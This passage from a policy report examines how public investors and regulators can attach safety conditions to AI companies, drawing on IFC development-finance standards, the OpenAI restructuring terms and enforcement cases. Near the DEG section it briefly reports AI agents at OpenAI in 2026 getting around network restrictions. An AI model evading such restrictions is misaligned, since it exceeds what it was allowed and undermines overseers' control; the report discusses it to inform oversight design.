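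The EU's 2025 investment plans are a good test of this idea. In February, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced €200bn for AI at a summit in Paris. *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026) shows that only €50bn would come from the Commission, largely from existing programmes. International investors, including Blackstone and KKR, pledged the other €150bn over five years, on the explicit condition that Europe simplified its AI rules. In November, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

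The direction of the bargain fits Saari's description, but the pledge may not have caused the delay. Several member states, the US government and many technology companies were also pressing for one. It is also unclear how much new money Europe got for its trouble. Warso asks whether the investors would have come anyway, given that venture funding for European AI companies rose from just over $10bn in 2024 to about $17.5bn in 2025. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) criticises the headline figures for mixing binding budgets with hopes of private investment. More than a year after the announcement, the Commission was still settling the structure of its own €50bn facility and had raised no private capital for it, according to EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?*

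If Warso is right, the EU accepted conditions without considering its best alternative, which was to wait. A government that competes for AI investment in this way is unlikely to impose safety conditions on the companies it funds. Britain's promise of "market terms" to founders is a milder case, since the fund is telling them that its money comes without unusual conditions.

### What only the state can supply

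A government has more bargaining power when it offers something that no private investor can match. For example, Iqbal describes how the Pentagon bought $400m of preferred shares in the rare-earths company MP Materials and lent it $150m, which a bank or a venture fund could have done. But the Pentagon also guaranteed a minimum price for ten years and made a long-term commitment to support purchases of the company's magnets. A private investor could hardly have made those commitments, so the company's next-best offer was much worse.

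Whether the state's other resources would work as well for AI safety depends on who needs them and what the law lets a government ask in return.

Computing time matters to startups and university groups, but it is trivial for a frontier developer, because 1 million processor hours equals about 114 chips running for a year.

**Energy and permits** matter to the largest AI developers, which need data centres with their own power supply or a large grid connection. If a data centre would earn its owner $2bn a year, connecting it to the grid a year earlier is worth about $2bn, or 40 times what the sovereign fund's $5bn was worth to OpenAI in the example above. But the law often restricts what officials can ask for. English planning authorities, for instance, can attach conditions to planning permission only if they are relevant to planning and to the development, which would rule out tests of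 AI models. The data centre's owner is also often a cloud company rather than the AI developer, and an AI developer can build in another country.

**Government contracts** have most influence over companies that sell to governments already, and over those that want a government's approval to reassure other customers.

Legal approval is the strongest of these, because a company that needs it can't get it from anyone else. Nippon Steel gave the US government a golden share to get its takeover approved, and G42 accepted security terms because it wanted American technology.

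A government with this power may not use it for safety. Washington bought its Intel shares with $8.9bn in grants and other awards that it had promised the company but not yet paid out. It could have asked for a great deal in return for releasing the money, but it accepted only a passive stake.

### How two attorneys general obtained safety terms from OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained some of the most far-reaching safety terms that any frontier developer has accepted from OpenAI, without investing in it. OpenAI began as a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California. In each state the attorney general, the chief legal officer, supervises charities and can go to court to protect their assets. OpenAI therefore needed both officials not to object when it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company.

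SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, had agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40bn in OpenAI, but the sum would shrink to as little as $20bn if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, therefore had leverage over OpenAI, which could lose up to $20bn if they blocked the restructuring. They had also written to the company in September to raise safety concerns after reports of deaths linked to its chatbot.

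OpenAI had first proposed that its non-profit would give up control. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices, and in October they announced that they would not oppose the revised version. The main safety terms were:

- On matters of safety and security, the new company's directors must consider only its mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The non-profit's safety and security committee can require the company to reduce risks, and can halt the release of a model.
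- The committee's chair attends the company's board meetings as an observer.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

A public co-investor would value the power to halt a release, but the attorneys general did not get it for themselves. They left it with a committee of the non-profit, most of whose directors also sit on the company's board, so the terms depend heavily on whether those directors are willing to stop a profitable release. The power over releases also did not prevent the mid-2026 incidents inside OpenAI's laboratory.

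Few other governments will have the same opportunity. Anthropic and Mistral were companies from the start, so no official can block their plans to protect a charity's assets. Jennings and Bonta could also ask about safety without stretching their powers, because developing AI safely was part of the charity's stated purpose. An official who reviews a merger on competition grounds would find it harder to demand a cyberattack test. The bargaining power also lasts only until the approval. Once the two attorneys general had given OpenAI the agreement it needed in October 2025, they could enforce the existing terms but had little left to offer in exchange for new ones.

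## How do development finance institutions attach conditions to private companies?

Development finance institutions routinely set terms in their deals, whereas the attorneys general of Delaware and California could set terms for OpenAI once, when the company needed their consent. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), which lends to private companies in developing countries and buys minority stakes in them, wrote the standards that many other development finance institutions use. A company that approaches the IFC knows from the start roughly what it will have to promise, so nobody has to raise the conditions late in the negotiation.

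### One IFC investment, step by step

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre outside Nairobi and asks the IFC to buy 15% of its shares to help pay for it. The table is based on the Sustainability Framework (IFC, 2012), which the IFC still applies, and on an IFC leaflet that explains the procedure to clients.

| Step | Who does it | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | IFC staff | The exclusion list |
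| Due diligence and risk category | The IFC's environmental and social specialists | Review summary, which the IFC publishes |
| Action plan | The specialists draft it and the company approves it | Environmental and social action plan |
| Local consultation | The company | Its own assessment of the project, published locally |
| Approval | The World Bank Group's board | Board paper with the reasons and conditions |
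| Contract and payment | The IFC and the company | Investment agreement |
| Monitoring | The company reports and IFC staff visit | Annual monitoring report |
| Complaint, if any | Local people and the IFC's ombudsman | Assessment report, sometimes an investigation report |
| Exit | The IFC | Contract for the sale of its shares |

The IFC's exclusion list covers businesses it refuses to finance, such as weapons and tobacco producers. The list is easy to apply because staff only need to know what a company makes, and it does not exclude data centres.

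In due diligence, the specialists read the company's records, inspect the site, interview managers and local people, and compare what they find with the eight Performance Standards:

1. Assessment and management of environmental and social risks
2. Labour and working conditions
3. Resource efficiency and pollution prevention
4. Community health, safety and security
5. Land acquisition and involuntary resettlement
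6. Biodiversity
7. Indigenous Peoples
8. Cultural heritage

The first standard, on management, requires the company to adopt a policy, identify its risks, put competent people in charge, prepare for emergencies, consult those affected and monitor the results. The company should avoid harm where it can, otherwise minimise it, and compensate for whatever remains. The other seven standards deal with particular subjects. Most of the technical detail, such as the pollution levels that a new factory should achieve, is in separate World Bank Group guidelines for more than 60 industries. Where these differ from national rules, the company must normally meet the stricter of the two. The World Bank Group can update the guidelines without reopening the standards, which would also suit AI tests.

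The specialists also give the project a risk category. Category A is for projects whose possible harms are significant and "diverse, irreversible, or unprecedented". Category B covers limited harms that the company can largely reverse, and Category C covers minimal ones. The data centre would probably be in Category B, or in Category A if it displaced a village. If the company had not yet chosen a site, the specialists would base the category on the risks typical of the industry and the location, and would finish their due diligence after the board approved the investment. Investors in AI developers are usually in a similar position, because they fund models that do not exist yet.

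Suppose the specialists find that the company has nobody in charge of environmental matters and plans to draw groundwater that nearby farmers use. The action plan might give it three months to hire a manager and require a water study before it drills. The IFC makes the plan a condition of its investment, and invests if it expects the company to meet its standards "within a reasonable period of time". A company with weak practices can therefore get the money and improve afterwards, and the IFC can check its progress against the plan's deadlines.

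In the investment agreement, the company promises to follow the standards and the action plan, report on both, and accept visits. It must also tell the IFC before it enters a materially different line of business, so that the IFC can assess the new risks. The IFC pays once the company has met the conditions for payment. If the company later breaks a promise, the IFC first works with it to fix the problem and uses legal remedies only if this fails.

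Two limits of this system matter for AI. Some equity investments come without an action plan or reporting requirements, and most public money in AI companies buys equity. The framework also defines social impacts as those on workers and the surrounding community. This covers the farmers near the data centre, but not people abroad harmed by a cyberattack by a model trained there.

The Performance Standards apply for the life of the investment. Once the IFC sells its shares, the company must still follow national law and keep any promises it has made to other investors, but it has no further obligations to the IFC.

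### How people can complain about the IFC

The IFC has had a complaints body, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), since 1999, and shares it with MIGA, the World Bank Group's insurance arm. The CAO's current rules are in a policy from IFC/MIGA (2021). Clients must agree in their contracts to let the CAO see their records and inspect their projects.

Suppose farmers near the data centre say that its wells have dried up theirs. They can write to the CAO in any language, without having to show that anyone broke a rule. The CAO has 15 business days to decide whether it can take the case and another 90 to hear both sides. If the farmers and the company agree to try mediation, the CAO arranges it. Otherwise the case goes to its compliance staff, who have 45 business days to decide whether to investigate, and then a year to circulate a draft report. The CAO can extend several of these periods,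 which together come to about 19 months, enough time for a frontier developer to release several models.

The investigators examine whether IFC staff followed the IFC's own policies when they reviewed and supervised the project, and whether any failure is related to the harm. They do not rule on whether the company broke the standards. If they find such a link, they recommend remedies, and IFC managers write their own action plan, which the board must approve. This gives IFC staff a reason to enforce a contract that they might prefer to overlook. A public AI fund's staff would also need such a reason, because the fund can lose money by enforcing a safety condition against a successful company.

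The CAO is less independent of the board than of the IFC's managers. In June 2026 the board rejected the CAO's finding that the IFC had broken its own policies when it invested in Cambodian microfinance lenders, according to the Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026). That month the board also decided to merge the CAO with the World Bank's other complaints bodies. The World Bank (2026) promised that the new body would be independent of management and that the CAO would keep working under its existing policy in the meantime. Dustin Schäfer of the environmental group Urgewald, writing in the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), objected that the board had approved the merger before anyone had written the new body's policy.

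The CAO's rules work best for harm in a particular place. People must show that a project affects or may affect them, and the CAO rejects complaints only about the global impacts of a global public good. Someone who feared that a company's AI model could help terrorists make a biological weapon would probably be unable to show that the project may affect them personally. But the CAO's head, the board, the World Bank Group's president or IFC managers can ask for a review without a complaint, for example when the harm may be particularly severe. A similar body for AI would depend heavily on such requests, since the victims of a cyberattack rarely know which model the attackers used.

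### How the standards reached other investors

In 2003 a group of private banks launched the Equator Principles, which apply the Performance Standards to loans for large projects such as dams and pipelines. More than 90 institutions had adopted the principles by March 2020. Day, in the American Bankers Association's *Banking Journal*, reports 118 institutions in 37 countries.

A bank that joins has less reason to fear losing borrowers to competitors with easier terms, because many competitors ask for the same things. Investors in a funding round are in a similar position when they all insist on the same condition. But the principles are voluntary, and they cover project loans, not purchases of shares. AI developers raise much of their money from venture funds and technology companies, which would need an agreement of their own.

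Other development finance institutions took up the standards more directly. Wachenfeld and Courdesse (2024), in *Fit for Purpose?*, found that the largest institutions write their own requirements, while many smaller national ones use the IFC's, sometimes adding stricter rules. When several of them invest in the same company, the IFC tries to agree with the others on what due diligence found and what the company should do about it, which reduces conflicting demands on the company. IFC's *ESG Policies and Standards* estimates that $4.5 trillion has been invested under the standards over the past decade, although this includes investments under principles that the standards only inspired.

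The standards also reach companies through banks and funds that take development money and invest it onward. Wachenfeld and Courdesse report that this route accounts for 30% to 50% of most development finance institutions' investment. The British Business Bank and KfW Capital use the same route when they put public money into venture funds.

The IFC cannot inspect every company that a fund backs, so it passes the work to the fund. The fund has to apply the exclusion list and set up its own system for checking environmental and social risks. If its portfolio has moderate or high risks, it must also make its riskier companies follow the relevant Performance Standards. How much of the fund's business this covers depends on what the IFC bought:

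- If the IFC lends a bank money for a stated purpose, such as microfinance, its requirements cover that purpose and any similar lending from the bank's own money.
- If it buys shares in the bank or fund, they cover everything the bank or fund finances from then on.

Buying shares in a venture fund could therefore give a public investor some influence over AI companies that receive none of its money. The fund's other investors would have to agree, and the effectiveness of the duties would depend on the fund's checks. Wachenfeld and Courdesse found that development finance institutions tended to ask whether a fund had a risk system, not whether it worked. The institutions also disclosed little about where the money ended up. The study analysed written policies and relied on other research for how these work in practice.

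### The IFC's draft code for technology companies

The Performance Standards were a poor fit for companies whose main product is software. A report by Guarini Global, a law and technology programme at New York University, examined the problems that digital projects create for the IFC's risk assessments and remedies. Two IFC lawyers, Myers and Nejkov (2020), had already proposed a Technology Code of Conduct to fill part of the gap. They wrote their paper, *Developing Artificial Intelligence Sustainably*, in their own names and not for the IFC.

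The draft code has twelve principles. Benefit, inclusiveness and fairness are the core values, which take priority if principles conflict. Six safeguards follow from them: transparency, informed consent, validation, security, responsibility and accountability. The last three, governance, proportionality and continuity, concern how to apply the rest. Under continuity, a company that sells or licenses its technology should consider whether the new owner will keep to the code.

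Principles like these were common by 2020. Myers and Nejkov cite an inventory by the non-profit group AlgorithmWatch that listed more than 80 frameworks for AI. The two lawyers added a matrix of what companies should do at each stage of growth. These are three examples from the matrix, in Myers and Nejkov's *IFC Technology Code of Conduct* (2020):

| Principle | Emerging company | Later-stage company | Mature company |
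|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | A separate team tests algorithms on separate data | Repeats the tests periodically and when concerns arise | Has an independent party audit the methods and results |
| Security | Understands and fixes its main weaknesses | Documents the weaknesses and its controls | Checks them regularly as part of company-wide risk management |
| Accountability | Has a way for people to complain | Adapts it to the risks and to those affected | Reports to those affected on how well it works |

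This design suits venture investing because a startup can accept light duties now and agree in advance to heavier ones as it grows. An investor could write the matrix's later columns into the first contract, while the investor still has bargaining power. However, the matrix sorts companies only by maturity, so a young AI company with a very capable model would face the lightest duties when it might most need an outside test.

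Developers of large language models probably could not have met another requirement. Even an emerging company had to ensure that none of its algorithms was a "black box", and developers at later-stage companies had to be able to trace individual decisions. Nobody can fully explain why a large neural network gives a particular answer, so the IFC would have had to turn such companies away or ignore the rule.

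Myers and Nejkov planned to collect comments, test the code with selected IFC clients and then launch it with a group of supporters, as the banks had done with the Equator Principles. The IFC does not seem to have adopted the code, which is absent from its current list of policies and standards. That list still consists of the Sustainability Framework, the industry guidelines and a method for assessing corporate governance. IFC staff may have used the draft informally when assessing technology companies.

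### DEG's model clauses for technology investors

DEG is a KfW subsidiary that finances companies in poorer countries. Its undated guidelines, *Responsible Investment in Technology*, give fund managers a questionnaire, an action plan template and a list of contract terms. The consultancy Steward Redqueen developed the guidelines for DEG and AfricaGrow, a fund that supports African startups, and three venture capital firms tried them out.

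The questionnaire, called the risk navigator, sorts eleven risks into four groups. The first group covers risks from the technology itself, such as privacy violations and unequal treatment by algorithms. The second covers risks from the business model, such as misinformation and abuse of market power. The third concerns companies that change how people work or live, such as ride-hailing platforms, and the fourth concerns countries or industries with weak regulation. The investor rates each group low, medium or high and averages the four ratings.

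Averaging the ratings could hide a serious danger. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, a company with a high technology risk and low ratings elsewhere would score 1.5, halfway between low and medium. DEG partly avoids this by advising investors to bring in an outside specialist for any group with a high rating, whatever the average.

The investor then assesses how well the company manages its risks and agrees an action plan with it. DEG suggests these terms for the deal:

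- In the term sheet, the company promises its best efforts to meet the fund's standards.
- In the contract, it commits to carrying out the action plan by the agreed dates.
- It reports on its compliance at least once a year.
- It reports a serious incident, fatality, accident or injury within 24 hours, and sends a detailed account of the causes and remedies within 30 days.
- It helps the fund to visit its sites and check its activities.

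A public AI investor could copy most of this list, and the notice periods suit AI much better than a yearly report. But the suggested terms include no veto, no put option and no right to withhold money. DEG leaves enforcement to the fund's own policy, under which the fund should make reasonable efforts to enforce the action plan, in court if necessary, or sell its stake on reasonable terms. An AI company with other investors waiting to buy that stake would not worry about the threat of a sale.

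On AI, DEG covers bias, misinformation and automated decisions in sensitive areas such as lending, recruitment and health care. It refers investors to a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and suggests extra scrutiny of systems that automate decisions about people's health or livelihoods. It also notes that existing exclusion lists do not cover technology, and suggests that a fund might exclude, for example, video games with "loot boxes" (paid mystery rewards).

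The navigator does not prompt investors to ask whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or whether it might act against its developer's instructions. DEG recommends international standards for information security, but mainly to protect personal data, and does not mention the theft of a model's weights. The checklist for selling a stake covers the buyer's intentions for the company, but it focuses on users' data and rapid growth.

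These omissions make sense because DEG wrote the guidelines mainly for startups in emerging economies, few of which train advanced models. An investor in a frontier developer would need to add the missing questions and redraft the incident clause. The AI agents that got around network restrictions at OpenAI in 2026 caused no reported deaths or injuries, so the company could have disputed whether this was a "serious incident". The 24-hour period should also start at the first sign of trouble, because OpenAI's engineers noticed one weeks before they understood it.

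### The revision of the IFC's framework

In April 2025, the IFC began revising its Sustainability Framework for the first time since 2012. IFC's *Sustainability Framework Update* (2025) scheduled a year of discussions and then public consultation until March 2028. The work has since fallen behind. Under the IFC's September 2026 timetable, the discussions will run until the end of 2026, and consultation on a first draft will start in January 2027. If the consultation takes the 12 to 24 months that the IFC originally allowed, it will end between early 2028 and early 2029.

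There is therefore no public draft that could mention AI, and the published discussion has not covered AI so far. In April 2026, IFC (2026) summarised civil society groups' requests, which covered climate, biodiversity, mining and oil, disability, Indigenous Peoples, consultation and public disclosure. Bank Information Center's *What should IFC prioritize in its updated Sustainability Framework?*, published that August, has seven priorities, and none concerns AI or digital technology. This is not surprising, because the groups that follow the IFC most closely mostly represent people whom its projects harm through land, water or work.

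AI could still appear in the draft, which the IFC planned to write internally between April and September 2026. The IFC says the new framework should be able to deal with complex emerging risks. It also consulted companies, co-investors, trade unions and industry experts, whose views the April summary did not include. The consultation will have two rounds, so governments and researchers who want the standards to cover AI will have at least two chances to say so.

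## How well have environmental and social conditions been enforced?

The IFC has attached environmental and social conditions to its investments since 1998, so evaluators have had plenty of time to check what companies and IFC staff did after signing. They know most about the investments that drew complaints. When the CAO, the IFC's ombudsman, found that the IFC had broken its own rules and that people had been harmed as a result, the IFC and the company usually failed to fix the problems.

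### What the evaluators found

The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), which assesses the World Bank Group's work, has the broadest sample. Each year it draws a random sample of 40% of the IFC investments approved five years earlier, leaving out those it is too early to judge. IFC investment staff rate their own projects on a six-point scale, and IEG checks the ratings. IEG itself rates investments the IFC has closed. IEG's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024) compares the ratings over a decade.

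The CAO's sample is much smaller and covers only cases in which it found a breach. IFC/MIGA (2020), an external review commissioned by the two institutions' boards, collected the CAO's ratings of how the IFC had responded. The CAO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) has newer figures on the remedial plans that IFC managers now have to write after an investigation.

| Who measured | Sample | Question | Result |
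|---|---|---|---|
| IEG | Random sample of IFC investments, evaluated 2013–15, 2016–18 and 2021–23 | Was the overall development outcome at least mostly successful? | 53%, 41% and 51% |
| CAO | 16 cases monitored since 2008 | Did the IFC act to remedy the breach and the harm? | 13% satisfactory, 37% partly, 50% unsatisfactory |
| CAO | 15 of those cases | Did the IFC change its own procedures? | 27% satisfactory, 53% partly, 20% unsatisfactory |
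| CAO | Remedial plans up to mid-2025 | Did the plans include the CAO's recommendations? | 88% |
| CAO | The same plans | Has the IFC fully carried out the commitments about the project itself? | 17% |

IEG's ratings are a poor guide to whether companies met their conditions. Environmental and social effects are one of four parts of the rating, alongside the project's business performance, its economic sustainability and its effect on the private sector. A currency crash can lower the rating of a company that met every condition. In an earlier period when overall ratings were falling, the environmental and social part showed no long-term change.

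IEG found that the IFC's work before investing, such as choosing the company and structuring the deal, strongly affects how a project turns out. The quality of the company was a factor in 41% of the 256 projects it examined from 2020 to 2023. A public AI investor might likewise achieve more by choosing careful founders than by supervising careless ones.

The CAO's figures measure enforcement more directly. The CAO judged the IFC's response to the harm satisfactory in only 2 of the 16 monitored cases, and half of the cases it had closed by 2019 were still in substantial breach. The IFC was better at changing its own procedures, which it can do without a company's cooperation. The remedial plans that the board has had to approve since 2021 adopt most of the CAO's recommendations, but the IFC has been slow to carry them out. The 17% will rise as later deadlines pass, although the CAO describes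 the figure as a sign of a persistent "remedy gap".

The CAO was judging how well the IFC followed the CAO's own findings, which the IFC often disputed. When it did, it generally did nothing to correct the breach, according to IFC/MIGA. The cases are also unrepresentative, since the CAO had only 51 open complaints in July 2019, while the IFC and MIGA had 4,378 active projects. People complain when something has gone badly wrong, so the average project is probably better than these. But people can complain only if they know that the IFC is involved, and Wachenfeld and Courdesse found that development finance institutions disclose little about the companies that their funds and banks finance. Nobody knows what share of all IFC clients breach their environmental and social conditions.

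These figures also don't compare IFC clients with similar companies that had no conditions. A 2007 study by the economists Bert Scholtens and Lammertjan Dam found that banks that had adopted the Equator Principles, the version of the standards that private banks use, had better-rated social and environmental policies than banks that had not. But banks with good policies may be more likely to join, and the study did not examine the dams and pipelines the banks paid for. A stronger study would compare pollution or accidents at similar projects with and without conditions. That is difficult because lenders choose which projects to fund, and companies that never took development money seldom publish the data.

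### Bridge International Academies

The IFC's investment in Bridge International Academies is the closest parallel to a public stake in an AI startup. Bridge ran low-cost private schools in Kenya, where teachers read scripted lessons from tablets, and used this model to expand quickly. Its backers included venture capital investors. The IFC bought $13.5m of shares in Bridge's parent company, NewGlobe Schools, between 2013 and 2016. The US government's development finance agency also lent it $10m.

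As an IFC client, Bridge had to meet the Performance Standards, including those on working conditions and community safety. *Kenya*, by Inclusive Development International, which campaigns for survivors of abuse at the schools, describes unlicensed teachers, many unregistered schools and few measures to protect children. An investor could have discovered the first two by asking Bridge for its licences and registrations, but abuse by a teacher is much harder to discover from documents.

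In April 2018 the East Africa Centre for Human Rights, a Kenyan organisation, complained to the CAO on behalf of parents and teachers about working conditions, pupils' safety and the refusal to accept children with disabilities. The CAO opened an investigation in October 2019 and sent staff to Kenya, where community members told them about sexual abuse of children at Bridge schools, according to the CAO's case page, *Kenya*. In September 2020 the head of the CAO opened a separate case on the abuse without waiting for a complaint.

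The investigation confirmed that dozens of pupils, and probably many more, had suffered sexual abuse (summarised in Accountability Counsel's *IFC Response to Child Sexual Abuse Investigation Fails Survivors; Evades Responsibility*). CAO staff learned of the abuse when they travelled to Kenya to look into a labour complaint and listened to what else people told them. The two public investors' routine supervision had not brought it to light in this way. An AI fund that relies on a yearly form would have the same weakness, because a company answers only the questions on the form. A right to talk privately to staff and users would help.

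The IFC sold its stake in March 2022, while both investigations were still under way. The CAO later found that the IFC had failed to meet its own requirements in both assessing and supervising Bridge, although its supervision of some issues had improved over the years. The CAO also found that the IFC had not done enough before selling to get Bridge to comply on working conditions, building design, water and sanitation, and safety on school grounds (CAO).

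The remedies came after the IFC had given up its influence as a shareholder. In March 2024 its board approved a remedial plan for the abuse. CAO's *First Monitoring Report* (2025) covers the plan's first year, during which four former pupils filed their own complaints that a teacher had sexually abused and harassed them. The World Bank Group's president, Ajay Banga, expressed remorse, but Accountability Counsel, a legal group that supports complainants, argued that the IFC's response offered the survivors no meaningful remedy.

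In April 2025, seven years after the parents and teachers made the original complaint, the board approved a second plan to address it. The plan's measures are for the Kenyan school sector in general, and include a workshop with the International Labour Organization on labour law, help with a training programme on building safety, and better access to complaints procedures. The IFC no longer had a contract through which it could require Bridge to repair anything.

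Bridge's investors could have kept some of this influence by setting conditions on their exit in the original contract. The IFC might have promised to sell only after an outside inspector confirmed that the schools met the standards, or only to a buyer who took over the obligations. Either term would have lowered the price or delayed the sale. A public AI fund would face the same trade-off, which would be even harder to accept if the company were about to list on a stock market.

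### The Tata Mundra power plant and *Jam v. IFC*

The IFC had little to withhold as a shareholder in Bridge, but it had strong contractual rights as a lender to the owner of Tata Mundra, a 4,000-megawatt coal power plant on the coast of Gujarat, India. It lent the company $450m in 2008. The loan agreement included an environmental and social action plan and allowed the IFC to withdraw its support if the company broke the terms.

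Much of the dispute was about warm water. The plant takes in seawater for cooling and releases it through an open channel. The IFC's standards, unlike India's, did not allow the released water to be more than 3°C warmer than the sea. The design exceeded the IFC's limit by a wide margin, and nobody told the company so, according to IFC/MIGA. People who fished nearby complained to the CAO in 2011 that the warm water harmed their catch.

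The CAO's 2013 audit criticised the IFC's supervision. The IFC disputed much of it and did not withdraw its support. Punishing the company for a design the IFC had accepted would have been awkward. The reviewers found that this happens fairly often: staff approve plans that do not fully meet the standards, and the company later refuses to pay for expensive changes because it thought it had complied.

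The Asian Development Bank had also lent to the plant and received a complaint. Its remedial actions were more effective than the IFC's, which IFC/MIGA attribute to the firm position of a committee of the Asian Development Bank's board. Both lenders were dealing with the same company and the same water, so this one case suggests that an investor's own governance can matter as much as its contract.

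In 2015 local people, led by a fisherman named Budha Ismail Jam, sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters. They argued that the IFC had been negligent and that the promises in the loan agreement were partly for their benefit. The IFC replied that a 1945 US law protected international organisations from lawsuits.

In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled seven to one against the IFC, holding that international organisations have the same immunity as foreign governments, which can be sued over commercial activities with a sufficient connection to the United States. But a lower court dismissed the case again in 2020 because the claim was really about conduct in India. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal in 2022. No court decided whether the IFC had been negligent. The CAO closed its case in the year to June 2025, 14 years after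 the complaint.

The people affected by the plant had not signed the loan agreement, so they had no simple way to enforce it. American courts sometimes let outsiders enforce a contract, but only if the parties meant the contract to benefit those outsiders and the benefit was immediate enough to suggest a duty to compensate them for its loss (IFC/MIGA). Public co-investors could write a safety condition that expressly lets hospitals using an AI model, for example, enforce the duty to test it. Founders would probably object to giving thousands of customers a right to sue.

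Lawsuits like Jam's can also make investors more passive. A fund that could have vetoed a model release but didn't is easier to sue for negligence than a fund that never had a veto. The reviewers advised the IFC to treat lawsuits as a secondary concern and to avoid them by supervising its clients well. Foreign sovereign funds that invest in American AI companies might be more cautious, since they would find it harder to argue that the harm had nothing to do with the United States.

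Banks sometimes pay without a court order. In 2020 the Australian bank ANZ settled with Cambodian families whom a sugar company had forced off their land. An ANZ subsidiary had lent the company money in 2011. More than five years before the settlement, the families had complained to an Australian body that hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The body could not order compensation, but it found that the loan was inconsistent with ANZ's own policies and later brought the two sides together.

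### Stopping payments in Uganda

Investors have more influence when they still have money to withhold. In 2015 the World Bank was lending Uganda's government $265m for a transport project that included a road between Kamwenge and Fort Portal. Local people reported that construction workers had sexually abused girls along the route. The Bank suspended payments in October and cancelled the project in December. It also stopped paying for construction on two other projects run by the same national roads authority until the authority managed its contractors better.

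The threat was serious because the road was unfinished, the government would have to find other money for it, and the consequences spread to projects where nobody had reported abuse. A government that expects to borrow from the World Bank for decades also has a strong interest in good relations with it. Few AI companies would depend this much on a public fund.

The World Bank's decision to stop the money did not by itself help the girls, and it harmed people who needed the road and had done nothing wrong. Cancelling a loan also ends the lender's contractual influence over the project. Suspending payments and listing what the borrower must do to restart them would usually be a better first step, because it gives the borrower a reason to improve.

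The World Bank Group has also withheld money from a whole industry. In 2009, after the CAO audited the IFC's investments in Wilmar, a large palm oil producer with operations in Indonesia, the group suspended new palm oil investments until it had agreed on a global strategy (CAO). If a public AI fund learned that companies in its portfolio were skipping tests, it could similarly pause all new AI investments until it had a better way to check for this. The pause would also hurt careful companies, and private investors would be happy to replace the fund.

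### Why investors let breaches pass

Pressures inside the investing institution explain much of the weak enforcement. Staff who spend months on a deal want to complete it, and the reviewers warned that this may give them a reason to play down risks when information is limited. The same staff and their managers later have to decide whether to act against a client they chose. Until 2021 the CAO reported to the World Bank Group's president, and the IFC's managers lobbied him heavily about the benefits of the disputed investments. According to IFC/MIGA, successive presidents let these disagreements drag on, especially when a project harmed only a few people and otherwise seemed beneficial.

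The IFC has since separated some of these roles. Its environmental and social policy department reports directly to the head of the IFC and can veto projects before the investment committee. The CAO now reports to the board. A government that sets up an AI fund could separate similar roles from the start, so that the team picking companies does not also decide whether to excuse a skipped test.

Breaches are usually proven too late for the funder to use its investment as leverage. The reviewers found that a complaint took an average of 782 working days, about three years, to get from the first eligibility check to a final investigation report. Many reports came out after the client had repaid its loan or the IFC had sold its shares, and IFC staff then said they had no leverage left. The CAO has become faster since. In 2021, 58% of its active cases were overdue by its own standard, and by 2025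 none were.

Investors depend on the companies for much of their information. Even an honest annual report may be useless if nobody recorded the situation before the investment. In Jordan, members of the Al Balqa tribes complained that the country's largest solar plant, in which the IFC had invested, had cut them off from land they had traditionally used. The CAO found in 2024 that the IFC had not required adequate data on the local people before investing. The remedial plan therefore has to begin with a study of whether herders lost their livelihoods. An AI investor should likewise record how a company's current models perform in the agreed tests before it pays, or it will struggle to show later that safety has got worse.

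Harm can also go unremedied because neither the investor nor the company takes responsibility for it. The CAO investigates the IFC, but usually only the company can fix the damage, and it may refuse because nobody has found it at fault. If a bank or fund stands between them, each can blame the other. The reviewers proposed dividing responsibility according to each side's contribution to the harm, an approach developed by a group of Dutch banks and campaigners. Under this approach, an investor that contributed to the harm should pay towards the remedy, while one linked to it only through its money should use whatever influence it has to get others to pay.

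Enforcement often ends when the investor sells its stake. In the year to June 2025 the CAO closed a complaint about Delonex Energy, an oil and gas company in East and Central Africa, before investigating it. The CAO had found preliminary signs that the IFC had broken its own rules and considered the alleged harm serious, but decided that an investigation would add little because the IFC had already exited (CAO). An institution could therefore avoid some criticism by leaving a troubled company early.

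The IFC adopted principles on responsible exit in 2024 and an interim framework for remedies in April 2025. Bank Information Center, a group that monitors the World Bank, welcomed both in *Will IFC's Remedy Framework and Responsible Exit Principles Deliver for Communities?* but said that the IFC had yet to show how it would change its practice. The boards have ordered a review of the CAO's policy in 2026, and CAO's *External Reviews & Effectiveness Assessments* lists remedial plans and timelines among the review's five subjects.

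### When a company gains by breaking its promise

A company that cares only about money will keep a safety promise if

D × A × L > S

D is the chance that the investor detects a breach, A is the chance that it then acts, L is what the company loses as a result, and S is what the company saves by breaching the condition. Because D, A and L are multiplied together, a low value for any one of them can make the condition ineffective.

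In the earlier example, S is the £300,000 that each outside test costs the startup. The other numbers in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | D | A | L | Expected loss | Does the startup test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly report written by the company, fund reluctant to act | 30% | 20% | £1m | £60,000 | No |
| Laboratory alerts the fund to a skipped test, fund reluctant to act | 95% | 20% | £1m | £190,000 | No |
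| Laboratory alerts the fund, penalty nearly automatic | 95% | 90% | £1m | £855,000 | Yes |
| The same, but the penalty costs the company less | 95% | 90% | £250,000 | £213,750 | No |

Better monitoring alone is not enough. In the second row, the fund almost always learns of a skipped test, but the startup still saves money by skipping it because the fund seldom acts. The IFC has been in a similar position after many of the CAO's investigations. If a company put the chance of any consequence at 17%, the share of project commitments that the IFC has carried out, L would have to be about six times S to deter it, even if detection were certain. This is only an illustration, because that share does not measure the chance of a penalty.

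The last row covers what a penalty costs the startup. If the fund withholds a £5m payment and the startup sells the same shares to another investor for 5% less, the startup loses only about £250,000. That is less than the cost of the test, so the threat would not deter a breach even if the fund were certain to discover it and act.

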